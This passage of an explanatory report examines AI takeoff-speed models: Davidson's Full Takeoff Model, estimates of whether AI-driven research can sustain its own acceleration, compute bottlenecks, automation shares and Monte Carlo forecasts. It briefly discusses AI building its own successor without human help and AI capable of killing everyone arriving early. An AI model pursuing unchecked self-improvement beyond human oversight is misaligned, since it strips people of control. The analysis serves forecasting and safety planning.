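The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.56.

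Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain is also only in people's productivity, and research needs chips too. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect newer models to add more per point than older ones. Their calculation therefore suggests that AI progress wasn't sustaining its own acceleration over this period, but doesn't show that it won't start to soon.

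AI could also speed up research for a while and then run out of things to improve, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where testing a change takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

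### Whether experiments hold research back

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If 100 million AGIs have to share the same chips for experiments, many may have nothing useful to do. Davidson accepts that this could slow software progress. His model treats computation for experiments much as it treats laboratory equipment in hardware research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that it could also change the r > 1 condition. Whether it does depends on how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

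If σ is greater than 1, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by designing them better or testing ideas on small models. The condition is still that r, adjusted for the parallelisation penalty, must exceed 1.

If σ is less than 1, research output has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on researchers and compute, unlimited researchers could at most double output. No finite value of r is then high enough for software progress to accelerate on fixed chips. It could accelerate only if discoveries made later discoveries so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, historical estimates also count against it, including those in a 2025 report on a possible software intelligence explosion by Eth and Davidson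 for Forethought, a research group.

When σ is exactly 1, r times the researchers' share of research spending must exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any value in the table of newer estimates. The condition may be too strict, because it counts only the extra AI copies that better algorithms allow, and better algorithms also make each AI more intelligent.

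Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computation and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have bought a lot more computation per researcher.

They did, and the first estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1. But the authors then measured research compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, because improving larger models requires larger experiments. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ is –0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

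So the same data support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year into experiments and 10% into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

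The assumption is especially awkward for the second estimate. It holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose effect the estimate is meant to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the result near zero may partly come from how the data were constructed.

The first estimate has problems too. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute in another way, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. They say that their checks give qualitatively similar results, which is true of most of them. Adding training compute to the regression also changes the estimate completely, which shouldn't happen if the first approach is right.

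A second argument for a bottleneck is that the benefits of better algorithms may depend on training compute. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that newer algorithms save the most compute in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough compute to take advantage of them. AI could then discover excellent algorithms that have no benefit until someone builds enough chips to use them.

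They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale. We can't tell from past data how many of those exist, because AI companies have hardly ever had to look for them.

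*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only whether AI can take over the thinking in AI research and explicitly leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training. Even if the model's conditions hold, a shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration.

AI companies could learn much more about the bottleneck by studying their own research teams. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped almost as much as doubling both, compute for experiments would be a weak constraint. If it barely helped, 100 million AGIs might not speed up software research much until they had more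 chips.

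## How partial automation speeds up AI research

AI will be able to do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms long before anyone has 100 million AGIs. The Full Takeoff Model adds this work to the research people do. How much this speeds up research depends on how much the tasks that still need people slow down the rest.

Suppose ten researchers spend half their time thinking up experiments and half programming them. If AI takes over the programming, they can spend all their time thinking up experiments, so they have twice as many to run. Research goes twice as fast if AI can program twice as much as the researchers used to. If AI could program a hundred times as much, it would soon run out of experiments worth programming.

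### The cost of the tasks left over

Economists represent this with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". All three production functions in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* are of this type. With many equally important tasks, the formula is:

output = (average of input^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If ρ were 1, output would be a plain average, and enough code could make up for having no ideas. If ρ were very negative, output would be only as high as the input to the most neglected task. Davidson uses −0.5, though he calls the evidence about these bottlenecks only "weakly-relevant".

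Suppose every task starts with one unit of human work and AI then automates a share x of the tasks. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) units of human work. AI must do at least as much work on each automated task, because otherwise moving some people back would raise output. Output therefore rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x).

The upper limit comes from letting AI do an unlimited amount of work on its tasks. Because ρ is negative, the automated tasks then add nothing to the average, and only the human tasks count:

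maximum = ((1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent 1−1/ρ is 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum effect on output | Maximum effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.06 times | 1.20 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Extra AI labour brings output closer to the maximum, but with quickly diminishing returns. At 50% automation, output is 4.6 times the original if AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, and 6.6 times if AI does a hundred times as much. Automating more tasks helps more, because it raises the maximum.

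The choice of ρ matters little at first but much more as automation increases. At 6% automation, the maximum would be 1.13 if ρ were −1 and 1.36 if it were −0.25. At 50% automation, the same two values would give 4 and 32, instead of 8. Davidson ranks the strength of this bottleneck in research sixth among the inputs that most affect takeoff speed.

Even the minimum may be too optimistic, because it assumes that people move to other tasks immediately. If the programmers in a half-automated laboratory had nothing else to do, the range would be 1 to 4 instead of 2 to 8. Davidson lists this among the model's limitations, but thinks it matters less if AI takes over parts of jobs and people keep doing the rest. He cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do at least some tasks in most occupations but fully automate few.

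These multipliers also apply to the research done in a year, not to how fast technology improves in the long run. Because ideas get harder to find, a sudden doubling of research would speed up progress only for a while.

### What AI labour adds at wake-up

At the wake-up threshold of 6%, AI labour makes research at most 1.20 times as productive. Software research budgets growing at 25% a year would produce the same increase in about nine months.

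Wake-up has a much larger effect on training budgets. If it comes after 2030, growth in spending on the largest training run rises from about 20% a year to 97%. So at first, wake-up speeds up AI progress mainly by increasing spending.

The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates when AI labour becomes more important than rising human investment. It uses a simpler formula, called Cobb–Douglas, which is what the CES function becomes when ρ is 0:

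research input = people^(1−f) × AI^f

AI's contribution to the growth rate of software research is the share of tasks it does times the growth rate of the effective compute that runs AI researchers. Davidson assumes this compute grows about 100% a year, so with 6% of tasks automated, AI adds 6 percentage points to research growth. At 25%, it adds 25 points, the same as he expects from human investment after wake-up.

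Davidson gets nearly the same threshold for hardware research. He attributes 30% of the work there to equipment, so AI adds only 0.7 × f × 100%, but human investment also grows more slowly, at 17%. The threshold for spending on chips is higher, about 45%, because AI affects this spending by making the whole economy grow, and he attributes half of the economy's output to physical capital. Bottlenecks would raise all these thresholds. He suggests that 35% might be more realistic for software.

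In software research alone, AI labour already contributes about as much as the new money at wake-up. It adds 6 points, while wake-up speeds up the growth of human investment by 5 points. But with ρ at −0.5, this can't last unless AI learns to do more tasks, because more copies working on the same 6% of tasks could raise output only from 1.06 to 1.20 times its original level.

Some of the new money also pays for AI labour. After wake-up, the model quickly raises the share of the world's computation that runs AIs doing software research, up to a limit that Davidson gives as 20% in his summary and 10% in the full report. He guesses that an AGI would do the research of about 60 people, multiplying 10 for thinking faster, 3 for never resting and 2 for better motivation. These advantages bring research closer to the maximum, but at 6% automation the maximum is still only 1.20.

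The feedback gets stronger as AI improves, because better algorithms and chips let AI automate more tasks and run more copies on each. AI's contribution also multiplies that of human spending, so if each alone would double the effective amount of research, together they quadruple it.

### Research may come first

AI might be able to do much more than 6% of research tasks by the time it can do 6% of the world's cognitive work. Davidson assumes that research on chips and algorithms takes somewhat less training compute to automate than the wider economy. For example, AI that can automate 20% of tasks in the economy may already have automated 40% of tasks in research.

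In his table of training requirements, 40% requires about 14 times as much effective compute as 20%. If research has the same head start, AI can already do about 18% of research tasks at wake-up, which would make research between 1.2 and 1.8 times as productive. Money would still matter more for the size of training runs, but AI labour would already be helping research substantially before most investors had reacted.

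The main reason to expect a head start is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without selling it to anyone. Davidson expects this use to face fewer regulations and no customers who refuse to deal with a machine. Another reason, noted by Schneider-Joseph, is that computers can check many programming tasks automatically. The size of the head start ranks fifth among Davidson's most important inputs, just above the strength of bottlenecks.

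Early automation of research brings AGI closer only if the resulting improvements apply widely. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which make it useful in the economy. AI could become excellent at optimising programs, and use that skill to keep improving the algorithms for that task, without getting much better at work whose results are hard to check.

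Davidson's model can't represent this, because it assumes that AI's abilities depend only on effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they don't rule out that a narrow one would spread. For example, an AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

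### Equipment and chips

AI that can do every cognitive task still can't replace a laboratory, so Davidson reserves a fixed share of the tasks for machines and equipment. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs working with today's equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold and raise world output about sixfold.

These limits are very sensitive to ρ. If equipment's share of the work is α, the CES formula gives a maximum of α^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.5, a 50% share for the whole economy gives a maximum of 4, the figure in the *Takeoff speeds report*, but a 30% share for hardware research gives only about 11. A maximum of 100 requires ρ to be about −0.26, so Davidson must think that brainpower can substitute fairly well for laboratory equipment. That seems optimistic for testing new materials, but less so for designing chips on a computer.

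New chip designs also take time to have any effect, because factories must first make a lot of the chips and may need new machines to do so. A better algorithm can run on every existing chip immediately.

Software research has a similar limit in the computation it needs for experiments, though nobody knows how tight it is.

### How much of the work AI does now

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began pasting in short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 have used coding agents that can write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues add that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second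 quarter of 2026.

If AI did 80% of all AI research tasks, the CES formula would imply that research was at least 5 times as productive, and perhaps 125 times. Nobody claims a gain close to 125 times. Anthropic employees report a fourfold gain, which is probably too high and is still below the formula's minimum.

We can also use the formula to estimate AI's share of the work from the size of the gain. A fourfold gain would mean that AI does between 37% and 75% of the work, depending on how close research is to the maximum. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which corresponds to AI doing between 11% and 50% of tasks. These workers weren't all AI researchers, and they may have overestimated their gains.

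People's impressions of their own productivity are a weak basis for estimating how much AI speeds up research. In 2025, Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive, even though the developers believed the tools had helped. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is poor evidence about productivity in 2026, but it is still a good reason to want measurements that don't rely on self-reports.

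AI can write a large share of the code and still speed up research only a little, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over 80% of that. AI has automated 24% of their work, and the minimum speedup is a factor of 1.3. If researchers spend a third of the time they save on checking the AI's code, AI has in effect automated only 16% of their work, and the minimum drops to 1.2.

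People also ask for more code when it takes less effort to produce. An engineer who wouldn't bother to write one test by hand may ask an AI for twenty. These tests all add to the line count, although most are worth less than the code people used to write themselves. Davidson's measure mostly avoids this problem because its weights date from 2020, before AI made code easy to produce.

AI now does more than write code. According to developers' own reports cited by Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic has also compared AI with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. In April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

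Choosing well is closer to what people call research taste, one of the skills that research may need humans for longest. The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. In one study, reviewers rated AI research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another found that AI systems trying to do research on their own had weaknesses in both taste and execution.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

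For AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had by itself made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues calculate an increase of only 9% per point from the reported fourfold gain.

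The true figure is probably well below 9%, because research needs chips as well as people. If salaries are a third of research spending, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4), or 3% per point. The gains in METR's survey would come to 2% to 4% per point even without this correction for chips.

Another method uses each input's share of the budget to estimate its effect on research. If companies divide their money sensibly, a 1% increase in an input that takes up 10% of research spending should raise research by about 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues use older data on the tradeoff between training and running AI to estimate that each extra point on the index is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI.

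To reach the 15% threshold, companies would then have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. If they spent a tenth of those budgets, each extra point would add 1.5% to 3%, close to the other corrected estimates. No AI company has published this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, although OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding suggests it could change quickly.

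In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list shortages of data, chips and experiments that could stop an acceleration, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Another reason for doubt is that apparent improvements in algorithms may often be improvements in training data. This could slow the feedback, because filtering out bad data helps only once, or strengthen it, because AI might be able to keep producing new training exercises.

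People at AI laboratories expect faster progress than forecasters do. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. On a related question in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%.

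Clark could be right even if progress doesn't accelerate, because an AI that builds its successor may still find each improvement much harder than the last. Progress could also accelerate while people still do some of the tasks.

The calculation also leaves out money, which is the main thing wake-up changes. Better AI attracts more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a version of their model that they haven't yet calibrated. In that version, the strengths of the research feedback and the financial feedback must add up to more than 1. Under the 9% estimate, the research feedback is 0.56, so the financial feedback would have to exceed 0.44.

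That may not take much. Under their estimate of how training compute affects the index, a rise in AI budgets of about 7% per extra point would be enough, or about 12% if a point adds only 3% to research productivity. They report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although some of that growth would have happened without better models, as more firms found uses for the existing ones. The financial feedback also weakens when extra money raises chip prices instead of buying more chips.

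## From wake-up to AGI in the simulations

With best-guess inputs, AI in the Full Takeoff Model takes about five years to go from 20% to full automation. Davidson builds up to that figure in stages, starting from a version of the model with no automation.

### Takeoff with and without automation

His toy model includes only human investment, as if companies used AI for demonstrations but never deployed it. At the early rate of 0.7 OOMs a year, the first three years cover 2.1 of the 4 OOMs. The remaining 1.9 OOMs take almost five more years at the later rate of 0.4 OOMs a year, for a total of about eight years.

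The full model without automation gives about 12 years, because it includes frictions that the toy model leaves out, such as the time factories need to switch to new chip designs, the large stock of older chips and the parallelisation penalty.

When AI also does research and makes the economy larger, takeoff shortens to about five years. The average speed rises from a third of an OOM a year to 0.8. Most of the acceleration comes close to the end, as the median doubling times in the simulations show:

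| Time before AI can automate everything | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Software improves only slightly faster five years before full automation than ten years before. Over the next four years, its doubling time falls from 2.4 years to about ten weeks. Davidson warns that world output grows too fast in the model, because AI starts doing each task there as soon as it is able to.

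Real algorithms already improve faster than most of these figures imply. If their efficiency triples each year, it doubles every seven or eight months, a pace the median simulation reaches only in the last two years before full automation. But the model started with software progress that was too slow, so its doubling times are a poor guide to how close AGI is.

### Ten thousand runs

To find out how much the result depends on the inputs, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn input values (a Monte Carlo simulation). Davidson had given the inputs conservative, best-guess and aggressive values. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. For the returns to software research, half the initial draws are between 0.8 and 1.25 and half between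 1.25 and 5.

Davidson instead bases the AGI training requirement on Cotra's distribution, shifted up by one order of magnitude. He also lowers from 10% to 4% the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used.

Some inputs are correlated. If spending grows quickly in one part of AI, it usually grows quickly in the others. When AGI is harder to develop, the gap is usually wider and investment usually grows more slowly, since budgets are already larger by the time companies get close to AGI. Davidson suspects he made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes. But the extremes are limited because no draw can go beyond his conservative and aggressive values.

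If a combination implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, the program keeps the AGI training requirement and draws the rest again. It keeps that requirement because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for how far AI seemed from being transformative.

| Percentile | Length of takeoff | Length of takeoff if AGI is easier |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
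| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

The median takeoff is 2.9 years, about two years shorter than the best guess. About half of the difference comes from the redraws, which lower the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. The other half comes from runs in which research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

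These percentiles include only runs that reach full automation before 2100, which 89% of the main set do. The excluded runs probably have long takeoffs, so the upper percentiles are somewhat too low. (Davidson's text also gives the 90th percentile as about 11 years, while his table has 12.5.)

In the version with easier AGI, the median training requirement is about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. The median date for full automation moves from 2043 to 2034, and takeoff shortens to 1.7 years because the gap is usually smaller and there is more room to scale.

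### Counting from wake-up

All these durations start at the 20% mark, not at wake-up. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results on the model's website, has no column for the time from wake-up to full automation, but it does give dates:

| Milestone | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | 2036.6 | 2044.6 |
| AI can automate 20% of research tasks | 2036.7 | 2044.6 |
| AI can automate 20% of all cognitive tasks | 2038.3 | 2046.5 |
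| AI can automate 100% of research tasks | 2042.9 | 2051.2 |
| AI can automate 100% of all cognitive tasks | 2043.3 | 2051.5 |

The median dates for wake-up and full automation are 6.7 years apart, but this isn't the median time between them, because the two medians may come from different runs. For example, the median dates for 20% and 100% automation are 5 years apart, yet the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years.

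The research milestones give a better estimate. Wake-up has almost the same distribution of dates as 20% automation of research, and full automation of research comes only slightly before full automation of everything. The median time from 20% to full automation of research is 4.3 years. If wake-up and 20% automation of research also come close together in individual runs, the typical time from wake-up to full automation is between four and five years. About one run in ten would take less than 1.6 years, and one in ten more than 14.6 years. The mean is about seven years because a minority of runs are very slow.

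*Takeoff speeds update*, the 2025 revision of the model's inputs, calls this period "crunch time". It lasts about four years with the original inputs, close to the estimate above, and two to three years with the revised ones.

How abrupt the change looks depends on the measure. *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a median of 2.4 years for annual economic growth to rise from 5% to 20%, but also a 74% probability of a "slow takeoff". If this is Christiano's definition, which concerns only how fast output doubles, a takeoff can count as slow even if automation goes from 20% to 100% in three years.

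### Fast and slow scenarios

In the best-guess scenario, full automation comes in 2044, so AI passes the 20% mark around 2039. The website's settings produce earlier dates. Kannegieter, who reviewed the model, gives 2040 for the best-guess settings and 2027 for the aggressive ones. Much of the difference between 2044 and 2040 may come from letting AI replace some training with more thinking time, which brings the date forward by about five years.

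A gap of 2 OOMs makes takeoff much faster, especially if there are plenty of spare chips. At the steady rate of 0.4 OOMs a year, crossing it would take five years. If the largest run can also grow tenfold by taking a larger share of the world's chips, crossing it takes only two to three years in the toy model.

With enough spare chips for a hundredfold increase, one buyer could take most of a year's chip output and cross the whole gap in a single training run. At the aggressive end of Davidson's range, the largest run's share grows 450% a year, which comes close to this because it multiplies the share by 90. Davidson reports that many of the simulated takeoffs lasting less than a year result from a small gap combined with ample chips. In others, AI has already automated much of AI research when takeoff begins.

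In this scenario, with a gap of 2 OOMs, wake-up comes only about 0.7 OOMs before the 20% mark, or roughly a year at the toy model's faster rate. A government that began planning at wake-up might still be writing its first proposals when the decisive training run started.

The slowest takeoffs combine a wide gap with poor returns to research. Suppose the gap is 7 OOMs, spare chips cover 1 of them, and poor returns reduce steady growth from 0.4 OOMs a year to 0.3. The other 6 OOMs would then take 20 years without automation. AI would shorten this, but by less than usual, because extra research would achieve less. The reinforcement-learning story also has a 7-OOM gap, but the model's takeoff there lasts only about 8.6 years, so a wide gap alone doesn't produce the slowest takeoffs.

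### Kokotajlo's settings and the record

When the model came out in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo entered values closer to his own views. He lowered the AGI training requirement to 3e29 FLOP and the gap to 2 orders of magnitude. He also raised the returns to software research to 2.5, undoing Davidson's decision to halve them. With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and a singularity, when progress becomes almost vertical, comes in mid-2028. This timeline was close to a story he had written almost two years earlier about how the next few years might go.

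So far, his figures for research look plausible, though the evidence is too vague to test them properly. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that late-2024 systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with 1% to 10% as a reasonable range. For 2026, the productivity gains that technical workers reported in a survey would fit anything from 11% to 50%.

The compute figures fit less well. With Kokotajlo's settings, automating 32% of tasks takes about 7e27 effective FLOP, and automating the same share of research tasks takes somewhat less. The projections given earlier for the largest training run of 2026 are all higher, ranging from 1.2e28 to 1e32. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, Grok 4 had already reached 1.2e29 in 2025, enough to automate over 80% of cognitive tasks.

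It couldn't do that, so either algorithms have improved much more slowly than in the simulation, or AGI takes more than 3e29 FLOP. A higher requirement would delay AGI, but real training runs have grown faster than in the simulation, so mid-2028 remains possible. For comparison, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts nearly complete automation of AI research about four years later.

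*Takeoff speeds update* reaches a date similar to Kokotajlo's in a different way. It raises growth in effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to 12 times, which alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Its 2.5% estimate lowers the AGI requirement to about 2e32 FLOP, which alone moves full automation to 2032. Together, the two changes move it to late 2028.

The average date across the final scenarios is 2030, with 2026 in the aggressive scenario and 2035 in the conservative one. The aggressive scenario already looks wrong. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026, less than in Kokotajlo's simulation, and half of them by the end of 2027.

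### Which inputs matter most

Davidson tested each input's influence on takeoff speed by moving it from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. These seven matter most:

| Rank | Input | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI training requirement | How much effective compute AGI takes, and so how much room to scale is left |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | How much further AI has to go after the 20% mark |
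| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | How much faster research goes with more researchers |
| 4 | Returns to software research | How much better algorithms get with each doubling of research |
| 5 | Head start for research | How much easier research is to automate than other work |
| 6 | Bottlenecks in research | How much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest |
| 7 | Limit on extra thinking time | How much training compute AI can replace by thinking longer |

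Kannegieter found that lowering λ, which represents the parallelisation penalty, from 0.7 to 0.1 adds five years under the best-guess settings. But this is an extreme change, because with λ at 0.1, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 7% more productive.

Neither the wake-up threshold nor the growth rates that change at wake-up are among the seven. One reason is that takeoff is measured from the 20% mark, when spending has already been accelerating for a while, so moving the threshold affects when takeoff starts more than how long it lasts.

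Testing one input at a time also understates the importance of spending. If purchases of AI chips grew by 40% a year instead of 22%, the toy model's eight-year takeoff would shorten by a little over a year. But Davidson expects fast growth in chip purchases to come with fast growth in research budgets and the size of training runs. A shift in investors' mood could change all three at once.

### Why a longer takeoff can bring AGI forward

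Suppose AGI requires 1e36 FLOP in every case and only the gap changes:

| Gap | Effective compute for wake-up | Effective compute for 20% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 2.2e33 | 1e34 |
| 4 OOMs | 4.9e30 | 1e32 |
| 6 OOMs | 1.1e28 | 1e30 |

Widening the gap from 4 to 6 OOMs lengthens takeoff, because AI has further to go after the 20% mark. But it also cuts the compute needed for wake-up by a factor of more than 400. AGI arrives earlier because investors then increase their spending much sooner, and AI helps for longer with the research that leads to AGI.

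This is true only if the AGI requirement stays the same. When the requirement varies, early AGI usually comes with a short takeoff, because both are more likely if AGI is easy to train.

Help from weaker AI also means that a high compute requirement delays AGI less. In the model, AGI arrives in 2038 if it requires 1e33 FLOP and the gap is 3 OOMs, and in 2050 if it requires 1e39 FLOP and the gap is 6 OOMs. A requirement a million times higher thus delays AGI by 12 years, compared with 19 in Bio Anchors. Davidson concludes that not reaching AGI before 2060 probably requires both a very high compute requirement and a narrow gap.

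*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* presents the tradeoff between takeoff length and AGI date as a lesson that applies even for readers who reject the compute-based approach. The critic who examined the model's code disagrees. He accepts that widening the gap brings AGI forward in the model if nothing else changes, but argues that in reality, whatever slows takeoff might also delay AGI in other ways.

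For example, practical obstacles might slow automation beyond 20%. They could also make it harder for AI to fill in for scarce human researchers, and make AI more expensive to adopt, so that customers wouldn't pay for models that think for a long time. The critic models these effects by widening the gap to 7 OOMs, lowering ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and removing the tradeoff between training and thinking time. At that ρ, automating half of research makes it at most 3.5 times as productive, down from a maximum of 8. Takeoff takes longer and AGI comes later, although its training requirement hasn't changed.

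Much of that delay may come from removing extra thinking time, but the critic's objection doesn't depend on these particular values. To apply the model's result to the world, we need to know why the gap is wide. If the easy tasks are easier for AI than expected, it can help with research earlier, and Davidson's conclusion makes sense. If firms struggle to use AI for the harder tasks, there is no reason to expect AGI sooner. The most important correlations he lists for the Monte Carlo runs don't include one between the gap and research bottlenecks.

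The critic makes a similar objection to Davidson's claim that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. Davidson argues that AI is already improving quickly and will probably improve faster after the 20% mark. If ten years of that progress doesn't produce AGI, it must be far harder to develop than AI at the 20% mark, which he expected to be far beyond the AI of 2023.

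But a shortage of good data could stall progress on the harder tasks and lead investors to cut spending. Takeoff could then last well over ten years even if AGI needed only a moderate amount of compute. The Full Takeoff Model can't produce this outcome because its investors never lose interest after wake-up.

### Delays, data and sudden jumps

In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is able to. If firms take years to adopt AI, it contributes less to research and growth in the meantime, and AGI comes later. Davidson expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, the two areas that matter most for further progress.

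Delays in adopting AI could make its impact more sudden. Suppose capabilities take five years to go from 20% to 100%. If AI at the 20% mark takes five years to spread through the economy and AGI takes only one, their impacts arrive one year apart.

Davidson also expects a much shorter gap than the model predicts between AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output and AI capable of killing everyone. He finds it plausible that the latter will come first.

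The model leaves out data, which could make its takeoffs either too fast or too slow. Davidson suggests defining the gap more broadly, so that developers could cross it with more compute or with better data and training environments. Investment and automation would help produce data too. But when he wrote, the supply of high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years the way compute and algorithms were.

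In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Kannegieter gives reasons to expect a shortage of suitable training data. Existing data misses many rare situations, correct answers can be expensive to obtain, and experts have never written down much of what they know. Kannegieter argues that adding compute to 2020 models won't solve these problems, so progress may have to wait for new techniques.

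Reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check has since let models train without examples written by experts. Tasks that are hard to check remain a problem, so part of Kannegieter's objection stands.

The model also assumes that AI improves continuously as research and compute increase, but takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope has no sudden steps but is very steep.

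A true jump could take AI across even a wide gap almost at once. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing, but tentatively gives a 6% chance that more than ten years' worth of progress will happen in one step around the human level.

Davidson adjusts the Monte Carlo results by eye to get his own forecast. He adds about 10 percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because of possible jumps. He also makes takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow for slow deployment in research and for work such as gathering data. The two changes roughly cancel at the median, which stays at 3 years, but they widen the range. He gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and the same chance that it lasts more than 20 years.

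His median for research tasks alone is 5 years. Wake-up and 20% automation of research happen at almost the same time in the simulations, so he would probably expect the time from wake-up to AGI to be about the same.

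## Takeoff models without a wake-up switch

In the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), investors pay little attention to AI's future until AI can do 6% of cognitive work. Two later models have no such threshold. In Epoch AI's GATE, investors know from the start what AI will be worth and spend accordingly. In the AI Futures Project's model, spending doesn't respond to AI, and AI progress accelerates because AI does research.

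### Investment with perfect foresight

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) presents the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which spending on chips and research produces effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them. The digital workers produce the world's output together with people, machines and buildings, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

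An imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, runs this economy. Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. The planner aims to make people as well off as possible over time, discounting the future by 5% a year.

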